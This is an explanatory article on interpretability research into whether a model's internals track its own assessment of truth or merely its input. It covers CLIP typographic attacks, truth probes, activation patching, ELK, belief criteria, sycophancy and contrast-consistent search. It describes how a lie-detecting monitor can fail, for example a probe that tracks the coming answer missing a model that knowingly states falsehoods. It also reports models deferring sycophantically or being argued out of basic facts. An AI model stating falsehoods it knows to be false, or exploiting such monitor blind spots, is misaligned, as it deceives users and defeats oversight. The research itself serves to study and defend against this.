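# Telling apart what an AI model represents as true and what its input says

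## What is the difference between what a model represents and what it is told?

AI models take in claims from many sources, such as a user's message, a document returned by a search tool, or a sign in a photograph, and any of these can be wrong. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, want to know whether a model's internal state reflects an evaluation of a claim as true or only the fact that somebody made it.

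Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied OpenAI's image model CLIP. They found neurons that respond to an idea in several forms, including one that responds to a picture of a spider, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider". This made CLIP easy to mislead with written words. CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple correctly, but when the team put a paper label reading "iPod" on it, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with near certainty. OpenAI called this a typographic attack and noted that it requires only pen and paper.

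CLIP scores how well an image matches captions it is given, and does not write captions itself. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, describes the task as picking which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets actually accompanied a given image. To use CLIP as a classifier, a person writes one caption per category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and takes the caption that best matches the image.

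The arithmetic of "matches best" matters here. CLIP computes the cosine similarity *s* between the image's vector and each caption's vector, a number that is higher the more nearly the two point the same way, and converts the similarities into probabilities:

p(caption k) = exp(t·s_k) / Σ_j exp(t·s_j)

where *t* is a multiplier that CLIP learned in training. The sum runs over the captions on offer and no others, so the probabilities add up to 1 even if every caption is a poor description. A large *t* also turns small leads into big ones: at t = 100, a lead of 0.05 in similarity gives odds of about 148 to 1. "Near certainty" about the iPod therefore means that the "iPod" caption beat the "Granny Smith" caption, perhaps by little. The choice of captions can change the result a good deal. In another test OpenAI gave CLIP photographs of faces and a list of labels that included terms such as "criminal",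 and CLIP put about 32.3% of the people aged 0 to 20 under such terms. Once the list also contained "child", the figure fell to about 8.7%. The pictures had not changed.

In the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah cautioned that statements about the apple picture like "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod" were too strong for the evidence then available. No category name on the list means "an apple with a note on it". CLIP might well "know" (the quotation marks are Shah's) that the picture contains an apple and a piece of paper, and still match it best to "iPod" when each caption can contain only one name.

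Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied in a comment that the problem had "already been solved", and linked to a thread and a video in which fuller captions removed most of the errors. Branwen concluded that CLIP "does know the difference" and that calling the trick an "attack" gave it too much credit. Branwen added that single category names make poor captions, since "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" means a dog in a set of pet photographs. Shah accepted the correction and drafted a note for the next issue.

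Cheng, Xiao and colleagues later measured the effect in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024). They printed the name of a wrong category onto each of 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. At first they gave CLIP two captions per picture, one naming the real object and one naming the printed word. Then they added two longer captions, each naming either the real or the false object and the word printed on it. Adding these captions raised accuracy by 30% for a smaller version of CLIP and by 58% for a larger one.

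That supports Branwen on the main point. Only the captions differed, so the image's vector must have contained information about the real object all along. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) had already separated that information from the spelling. The word "solved" is harder to defend, because whoever wrote the longer captions had to know which word was on the picture, and an ordinary user of a classifier does not. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) also cites a later benchmark in which misleading labels in real scenes cut the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. "Know" is a loose word too, since the captions test whether the vector holds enough information to decide between two descriptions.

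### Five things a readout may pick up

Language models raise the same problem. Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, when it is actually Canberra, and then asks which city is the capital. The user's sentence is a stated claim, a proposition that some part of the input asserts. It affects the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer while it processes the message. A readout is a quantity that researchers compute from these activations and interpret. If the readout differs between this message and one that names Canberra, the difference could have at least five causes.

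"Sydney" and "Canberra" are different strings before the model processes either one, and a readout may track only that difference. This happens in practice. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examined a task in which models predicted how dominant each of two entities was in a conflict of beliefs. Earlier researchers had taken results on this task as a sign that models monitor their own beliefs. But a simple classifier that saw only the stored vectors for the two names, before any context had affected them, did as well as the models or better.

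The activations may also represent who believes the claim. If a user thinks Australia's capital is Sydney, a competent model should represent that the user thinks so, whatever it has learned about Australia. This representation is an attributed belief. A model can confuse it with the facts by accepting the user's claim as true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) studies the opposite failure, in which the model fact-checks the user's stated belief instead of acknowledging it. If a user who has said they believe Sydney is the capital asks "do I believe that Sydney is the capital?", such a model answers no, because the capital is Canberra.

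The input also sets out a state of affairs, the described situation. In the bare Sydney message, this is hard to distinguish from the user's belief, because the user states the belief as fact. The difference is clearer in a longer text, such as a novel in which parliament has moved to Sydney but one character still thinks it sits in Canberra. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses short texts of roughly this kind, which state the colour a character believes an object to be and its different, real colour. When asked for the colour with no mention of belief or reality, the model defaults to the real one, meaning the one that is real in the text. No model learned this particular object's colour in training, so both answers come from the input and don't depend on the model's view of the actual world.

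Researchers usually want to find the model's own assessment of whether a claim is true, but the model may not have made one. It can learn in training that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and say so when asked, without checking a user's sentence about the capital as it processes it. To assess that sentence, the model would have to use what it learned to compute whether this particular claim is true.

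The verdict is the answer that the model is about to give. Just before the model produces "Sydney" or "Canberra", its activations have to contain the coming word in some form, so a readout at that point can predict the answer very well without showing what led to it. The verdict can in principle differ from the model's assessment. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of false facts that researchers implant by training, allows that a model might learn to act as if a statement were true "without really believing it". On how often this happens, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers its title question with "mostly not". It also reports that one standard way of extracting a direction for correct answers picks up "answer-ness", the property of being an answer at all, and is much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

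### Why the answer alone does not settle it

Suppose the model now answers "Sydney". It may have copied the last city name that appeared next to "capital". It may have taken the question to be about the user's opinion, or treated the message as the premise of a story. It may evaluate the claim as true, because it learned the wrong fact in training or because the user's assertion outweighed the right one. Or it may evaluate the claim as false and agree anyway, which is a form of sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy). These explanations all predict the same answer but call for different fixes. Teaching the model the correct capital would help if it had learned the wrong one, but not if it had learned the right one and was deferring to the user.

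A real transcript shows how odd the path to a wrong answer can be. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) prints the reasoning that a model wrote out for a user who claimed to come from Erdenet and to know that Erdenet was the capital of Mongolia. The reasoning restates the question as whether the capital is Ulaanbaatar, affirms that it "definitely" is, notes that the user might be confused, and ends with the answer "false". If the restatement is accurate, the right answer was "true". Ignorance is not to blame, and deference seems not to be either, since the text contradicts the user outright. The model appears to have slipped from "the user's claim is false" to "the statement in the question is false". Somebody who saw only the final word would probably put it down to sycophancy. (Written reasoning is itself output, and need not match what the activations encode.)

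Right answers are no easier to interpret. When Stanislav Fort added a handwritten label naming the correct category to every test picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. This doesn't show that CLIP became better at recognising the pictured objects, because it could read the answers from the labels.

Rephrasing the question helps, as the longer captions did with the apple. But each new answer is ambiguous in the same way, because it could reflect either what the model represents as true or what its input says. This is why researchers are interested in examining the model's activations directly.

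### Reading activations and changing them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, describes the stream as a shared state that the model's components read from and write to.

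Attention heads move information between positions. While the model processes the end of the user's question, one head can bring forward information about "Sydney" from earlier in the message, and another can bring forward information about who made the claim. Both heads add their output to the same vector. By the last token, a single vector can carry the words, the user's belief, the described situation, an assessment and the coming answer, so it is hard to tell which of these a readout has found.

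A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activation vectors. In the notation of *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), it computes Wh + b, where *h* is the activation vector and training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. For a yes-or-no property, the weights amount to one direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far *h* lies along it. If true and false statements separate along a direction, researchers call it a truth direction. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the approach to neuroscience, where researchers decode brain scans in a similar way but have to work with averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas in a network they can measure every unit. It also reports that Bürger and colleagues could read the truth of a statement best from the middle layers of small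 models such as Llama-3-8B.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a typical method for training probes. The researchers took 1,600 statements, 400 from each of four datasets, and recorded the activations at the last token of each statement, in layers at least 40% of the way through the network. They kept a layer only if its probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the training data, then tested the remaining probes on data not used to fit them.

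AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would stay the same if every score dropped by 0.5, but an alarm that goes off at a fixed score would start to make errors. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found a similar shift when switching from plain text to chat format, which moved a truth probe's scores as a whole but left the direction intact.

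A high AUROC shows that a linear classifier can recover the property from the activations, but not that the model uses the property, or even that the probe has learned the property it is meant to detect. The role-playing study acknowledges that its truth probes may track how coherent or how likely a statement is. Likelihood would then be a confound, a feature that varies with the property under study, so a probe may learn it instead. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a good test for this because it is false but is the sort of thing people write.

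To find out whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers change it and watch the output. Activation patching needs two runs, one in which the user names Canberra and one in which the user names Sydney, with the rest of the message identical. The researcher records the activations of the Canberra run, starts the Sydney run, overwrites the vector at one layer and one token position with its counterpart from the Canberra run, and lets the model finish. Let *D* be the score that the model gives to "Canberra" as its next word minus the score that it gives to "Sydney". A common measure of the effect is

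(D_patched − D_Sydney run) / (D_Canberra run − D_Sydney run)

which is 0 if the patch made no difference and 1 if it restored the Canberra run's preference in full. Repeating this over layers, positions and single attention heads yields a map of where the user's claim acts on the answer.

*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) describes such evidence as causal and "not merely correlational", which is its advantage over a probe. But it is still easy to read too much into it. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses that the results depend on which prompts the researcher pairs, how large a piece they swap and how they measure the change. The pairing matters in the Sydney case because the two messages differ in a word, in what the user believes and in whether the claim is true. A successful patch therefore shows that some difference between them affects the answer, but not which one.

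Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the model answers "Sydney" with a certain attention head in place and "Canberra" without it, the wrong answer depended on that head. In steering, the researcher instead picks a direction *v* and a strength α, and adds α*v* to *h*. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) mentions a common version, Contrastive Activation Addition, which takes *v* from the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of examples.

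A successful intervention shows that the injected vector affects the model's behaviour, but not necessarily that the model monitors its beliefs. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examined work in which experimenters injected a vector for one of the two competing entities and the model's predictions moved towards that entity. The experimenters took this as evidence of monitoring. But a model that computes its prediction from the names alone would respond in the same way, because the injection disturbs that computation.

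### What a monitor has to get right

These distinctions matter for monitoring a model's internals, for example with a probe that should raise an alarm when the model tells a user something it represents as false. Such a monitor has to compare the model's own assessment with its verdict. If the probe tracks the words instead of the assessment, the alarm goes off whenever a user mentions Sydney and capitals together, even when the model corrects the mistake. A probe that tracks the belief the model attributes to the user would measure the user's view instead of the model's. A probe that tracks the described situation would miss any falsehood that came from a retrieved document, because the claim is true in the situation the document describes.

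The worst error is to mistake the model's verdict for its assessment. The monitor is meant to catch a model that evaluates the claim as false and answers "Sydney" anyway, but a probe that tracks the verdict would score "Sydney" as true and raise no alarm. Ordinary test questions will not expose this flaw, because the model mostly answers them with what it also evaluates as true. A probe of the verdict and a probe of the assessment therefore produce nearly the same scores, and both can have an excellent AUROC.

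## What would show that a model holds a claim to be true and does not merely repeat it?

Two readouts can agree on every question whose answer researchers can check and still measure different things. The Alignment Research Center built a research problem around this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge the sequences by the predicted footage. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, would look fine to them. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering,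 and the diamond's owners want to extract that information.

The obvious approach is to train a "reporter", an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. Its training examples are simple cases in which people are sure what happened. Training might produce what the report calls a direct translator, which converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports it. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. Both answer every training question correctly, so nothing in the training clearly favours the direct translator. If people mislabel some examples, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their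 mistakes. The two give different answers only when the footage misleads people, and nobody can reliably label those cases.

Truth probes have the same problem. Researchers fit them to statements whose truth they already know, and for those statements "true" and "what an educated person would say" give the same labels. Requiring the readout to depend on the model's internal state doesn't help much. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. A human simulator could get this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible.

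### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

If agreement with the labels is not enough, a readout has to meet other conditions. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look for beliefs inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting people's beliefs don't work on language models. Someone who would rather win a dollar if P is true than if Q is true presumably thinks P more likely, but a language model cannot collect the dollar and may not care about it. To see what the four criteria rule out, suppose a readout tracks only whether somebody in the input has asserted a proposition.

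Accuracy requires the readout to be mostly right on questions whose answers the model should have learned, because true beliefs are worth attributing to a model if they help explain why it performs well. A readout that only tracks what the input asserts fails this test when the input contains many falsehoods, but it can do well when the input is mostly true. If a test has 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and the input asserts 90 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones, then labeling the asserted claims true and the rest false gets 180 of the 200 right without evaluating any of them. Herrmann and Levinstein mention other properties that coincide with truth on usable test sets, such as being true and easy to verify online. They also describe how probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained for accuracy scored over 80% on a set of common facts, but only 40–60% once the set included negated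 sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France".

A record of assertions does worst on coherence, the requirement that the readout be consistent with logic and probability and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If a user says that Sydney is Australia's capital and a document says that Canberra is, the record marks both claims as asserted, though at most one can be true. It also has no entry for "Sydney is not the capital", which nobody said, whereas a model that assigns "Sydney is the capital" a probability of 0.9 should assign its denial 0.1. But coherence doesn't show that a readout tracks truth, since a well-constructed novel and a consistent user's opinions are also coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein found that contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for beliefs mainly through this kind of consistency, is fragile.

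Uniformity means that one way of decoding works across subjects, so a probe fitted to claims about cities also works for claims about plants. A representation that only recorded particular words would fail this test. One that recorded whatever the input asserts might pass, because claims on any subject can be asserted. It would fail only if the test also included claims that the input doesn't assert. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as partly a practical requirement, because a decoding method that must be refitted for each topic is no use on topics where nobody knows the answers. They report some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found different truth directions for positive and negative statements even when both were about cities.

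The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence of use. But if the model defers to users, editing its record of what the user said can also change its answer. Other questions should help distinguish the two kinds of edit. Editing the model's own assessment of Australia's capital should also change where it would address a letter to the Australian parliament, but not its answer to "what did I say the capital was?" Editing its record of what the user said should change that answer. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that nobody has comprehensive tests for use, partly because true beliefs would help a deceptive model as much as an honest one but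 lead the two to quite different outputs.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria with linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it with calibrated probes, whose scores can be read as probabilities, and by applying probes to datasets they were not fitted to. Probes trained on diverse data yielded truth directions that were consistent across domains, which supports uniformity. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads.

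This is good evidence that models represent something related to truth. It is weaker evidence that they represent their own assessment of what is true, because a record of what others assert can also satisfy accuracy and use in part. Coherence would better distinguish the two, since such a record clearly fails it, but the models did less well on coherence. The uniformity result also depends on how researchers train the probe, so a probe trained on a single topic may still have learned something specific to that topic.

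### Other working definitions of belief

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. The economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder have since made a case for behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 that predicts many different responses to the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and how a social science experiment turned out. For each case they asked a model for 16 outputs, including probabilities, bets and yes-or-no decisions. The chance that the model says yes to decision *j* follows

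logit Pr(yes to j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), and α_j and β_j set how readily and how sharply the decision responds to the belief. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of the outputs and predicted the rest. For highly capable models the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, and weaker models did much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

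So strong models answer consistently, as if from one degree of belief. A model that merely repeated a phrase when a question resembled it would not do this. But the consistency does not show where the degree of belief came from, because a model that had fully accepted a user's false claim would bet and decide just as consistently.

A definition from October 2026 serves a different purpose, which is to label training data for detectors of "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them false. According to Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a model believes a statement if any one of three conditions holds:

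- The input contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool result that states it.
- The input contains some pressure to deny the statement, and the model affirms it once a minimal edit removes the pressure.
- The model achieved low error on training data that it could not have predicted so well without internalising the statement.

The first condition is convenient because anyone can apply it by reading the transcript, and the label holds for every model. But it counts a well-supported stated claim as a belief by definition, so we cannot use data labelled this way to tell whether a readout tracks the model's own assessment or the situation described. It can also conflict with the third condition. Suppose a search tool returns "Sydney is the capital of Australia" to a model that learned the capital is Canberra. If the tool result is clear evidence, the model counts as believing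 both claims, and either answer counts as a knowing falsehood.

The second condition comes closer to the model's own assessment, but its results need careful interpretation when the pressure comes from a user's claim. Deleting "I'm sure it's Sydney" removes both the pressure to agree and a piece of evidence about the capital. If the model then switches to Canberra, both answers may have matched what it represented as true at the time.

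How models handle the word "believe" might offer some evidence. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet sounds absurd when somebody asserts it. It doesn't sound absurd when a pupil reads "it is raining" off a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on such sentences and found that the models mostly recognised the difference. With reasoning switched on, the worksheet setting made the models 53 percentage points more likely to say that the sentence made sense, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence.

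The models did not seem to distinguish asserting from reading aloud by thinking about the speaker. Zheng and colleagues asked them what a person in a given state of mind would say, and separately which states of mind could lie behind a given sentence. The answers were inconsistent. The models said that a speaker who has evidence of rain but doesn't believe it would only deny that it is raining, yet they also said that this speaker might say Moore's sentence. In their written reasoning, they often recalled the paradox and applied a rule about it. A model can therefore use a learned rule to distinguish asserting from reading aloud in other people's speech, and this ability is little evidence of what the model itself holds true.

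### Whether "belief" is the right word

Sceptics think it is a mistake to speak of a language model's "beliefs" at all. Herrmann and Levinstein cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argued that a bare language model has no real knowledge because, at a fundamental level, it only predicts the next item in a sequence. Others object that models lack communicative intentions, or that nothing connects their words to the things they refer to. If these sceptics are right, models have no beliefs for a probe to detect.

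Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth about many things because this helped them reproduce. A network trained to predict text might likewise represent whether statements are true because this helps it predict. Their companion paper, *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), also treats whether models do this as an empirical question. Neither paper assumes that they do, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that if no representation meets their criteria, attributing beliefs to models will probably not be helpful.

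The reply succeeds against Shanahan's argument but does not address the worry about intentions and meaning. Monitoring, though, does not require the word "belief". Researchers can measure whether some internal quantity separates true claims from false ones, whether it still does so when the input asserts the opposite, and whether changing it changes the model's answers in the right way. They can do this without deciding what a belief is, and an alarm for false statements would work equally well whether or not the model has beliefs.

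The sceptics are still right that the word "belief" suggests something lasting, since people expect beliefs to persist at least until somebody gives a reason to drop them. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models' commitments last in this way. They count a model as holding a commitment if it endorses a proposition, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it, and they leave open whether this amounts to belief. In one conversation they got the model to agree that it and the user were friends, and that friends trust each other. Models including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner then accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Newer models held out longer, but the researchers still found conversations in which they gave up basic facts or suspended judgment on them. Because the researchers were searching for sequences of challenges that worked,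 the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

Even then, a model may change its answer without changing its belief. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that such experiments don't independently establish everything the model believed beforehand, what it took the challenge to be evidence for, or whether its later answer faithfully reported its belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria don't settle whether the belief changed either, since they require coherence at a single moment and leave change over time to later work.

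### Why being told something can be a good reason to change

An assertion is usually evidence for what it asserts, because people are right more often than chance. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *BASIL* that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence. How much the opinion should change the agent's mind depends on how reliable the user is and how sure the agent already was.

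With only two possible answers, the calculation is short. Suppose the model gives its own answer a probability *p*, and a source that is right with probability *r* independently names the other answer. By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of the source's answer become

(1 − p)/p × r/(1 − r)

which exceeds 1 exactly when *r* is greater than *p*. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, use this as their rule for when a model ought to switch. A source that is right 75% of the time should change the answer of a model that is 70% sure, but not of one that is 80% sure. In the second case the evidence still counts, and the probability of the source's answer should rise from 20% to about 43%. A truth probe that tracked the model's assessment should register that rise even though the verdict stays the same. Researchers who took any movement of the probe for contamination by the user's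 words would be penalising good reasoning. Only a source that is right half the time, no better than a coin, should have no effect.

Whether a model's new answer is correct doesn't show whether it had good reason to change its mind, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, therefore judge the change by the support available at the time. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, use definitions that also depend on whether the original answer was correct. Unsupported yielding is when a model drops a correct answer because a user objects without giving new information, and rational updating is when it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Across four small open models, average rates ranged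 from 17% to 74% for yielding and from 54% to 64% for updating. These definitions are easy to apply, but they leave out cases where good evidence leads a model to a wrong answer. The objection in their experiment, "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer and "Are you sure?", also provides some information, because it is weak testimony for that answer.

### Updating on a source and deferring to it

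If a model is updating, its response should depend on how good the source is, and to some extent it does. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models the same information either as "something else you learned" or as something that "someone said". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the hearsay version moved the models' stated probabilities less, by 2 to 9 percentage points. We don't know how large the difference should have been, because the dataset records only the direction in which each piece of information should move the probability. Shapira and colleagues attached a false claim to exam questions and varied who made it. Four frontier models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed it more often when they were told the source was more accurate.

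When a model defers to the user, its probability for a claim changes more than the evidence explains. Atwell and colleagues measure this by asking for the probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of an unnamed third party, and with the same opinion from the user. They compare the answers in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. If the probability goes from 50% to 60% to 75% across the three versions, the log-odds rise by about 0.41 because somebody holds the opinion and by a further 0.69 because that person is the user. The second rise is the sign of sycophancy, provided the user has no better access to the facts than the third party. Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

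A low rate of agreeing with users is not enough to show that a model weighs evidence well, because the model may rarely change its answer for anyone. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted only 27% of suggestions from a more credible source, compared with 98% for Sonnet, in a test where half of the suggestions were correct.

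Yang and Yeung showed how training can produce this pattern. They trained a small Qwen model to resist bare pressure and accept reasoned testimony, with no examples that depended on whether the source was reliable. As they gave more weight to accepting testimony, the share of reliable sources the model followed rose from 0 to 97%, while the share of coin-flip sources it rejected fell from 85% to 0. When they instead trained it on examples that stated the source's reliability, it made the right decision 84% of the time and required more reliable sources when it was more confident in its own answer. However, it used the reliability figure in the source's own testimony rather than a separate record of the source's accuracy, so a source that lied about its reliability could mislead it.

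None of these experiments shows whether the model's assessment changed along with its answer. To test whether models agree only to please the user, Shapira and colleagues told them that an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false claim had about as much influence as before, which is evidence against that explanation. But the models could still have a trained habit of agreeing regardless of who will see the answer. To distinguish that habit from a real change of assessment, researchers need a measure of the assessment that does not simply follow the user's words.

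## Do truth probes find the truth or somebody's stated opinion?

The usual candidate for such a measure is a truth direction, and the simplest way to find one is a subtraction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave models from the LLaMA-2 family lists of plain statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and recorded one activation vector *x* for each. They averaged the vectors of the true statements (μ⁺) and those of the false ones (μ⁻), and took the difference:

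θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

If the true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1), then θ is (2, 0). The second coordinate drops out because its average is the same in both groups, however much it varies from one statement to the next. To classify a new statement, the probe computes σ(θ · x), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (Marks and Tegmark first shift the data so that its overall mean is zero.)

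Logistic regression, the more common method, finds the direction that best separates the two groups. If the model encodes truth and some other feature along directions that are not at right angles, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the other feature. The tilt helps sort the statements but moves the probe away from the direction that encodes truth.

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide where to read the model's activations. Their prompt contained two statements with correct verdicts and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and they patched in activations from a run with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". The patch shifted the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the activations already contain the coming verdict. They took their vectors from the end of the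 statement, where the model has processed the whole claim but is not yet answering a question about it.

They then tested whether the direction θ affects what the model does. They asked models to label Spanish–English translations as true or false, and added θ to the activations while the model processed a false one. Let *D* be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". As in activation patching, the effect is the share of the gap in *D* between true and false translations that the change closes, so 1 means that the model labels false translations "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. For example, if *D* averages 0.8 for true translations and −0.8 for false ones, and adding θ raises the average for false ones to 0.56, it closes 1.36 of the 1.6 gap, an effect of 0.85. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a θ derived from statements about cities and their negations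 had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true translations had an effect of 0.97. The directions that logistic regression found in the same data had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although they classified the translations about equally well.

If a direction learned from statements about cities changes the model's verdicts about Spanish words, the model represents something general, but it is less clear from this test that it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also took a direction from nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely, and it had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 among the translations, so pushing the model towards "likely" also pushes it towards "true". Negated statements separate the two better. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the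 sentence false. Probes for likelihood scored below chance on datasets of this kind, whereas truth probes trained on both affirmative and negated city statements also worked on negated translations.

### Searching without labels

Marks and Tegmark had to know which statements were true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to avoid relying on that knowledge, because human labelers make mistakes that a probe can learn. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), instead uses the fact that a statement and its denial cannot both be true.

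For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers build two texts, one that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and record the model's activations on each. From every "Yes" vector they subtract the average "Yes" vector, and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot succeed just by recognising the last word. A linear probe then turns the two vectors into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise, on average over all questions,

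L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every text, so the second term, for confidence, penalises the smaller of the two probabilities unless it is close to zero. The confidence term is not enough alone either, since a probe could satisfy it by assigning both texts a probability near zero.

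| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe's answer to the question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first row and 0.15 in the last. These answers are opposite, but their loss is the same. Burns and colleagues knew that the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so they scored each probe both ways round and kept the better result. A CCS probe's accuracy measured this way cannot fall below 50%.

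Over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed able to recover what a model represents as true even when bad examples in the input led the model to answer otherwise.

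### Any yes-or-no feature reaches the best possible loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the problem with the table's first and last rows goes much deeper than a choice between two ends. Take any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. It might be whether the question contains the letter *q*. Now let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two terms of the loss become

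consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0

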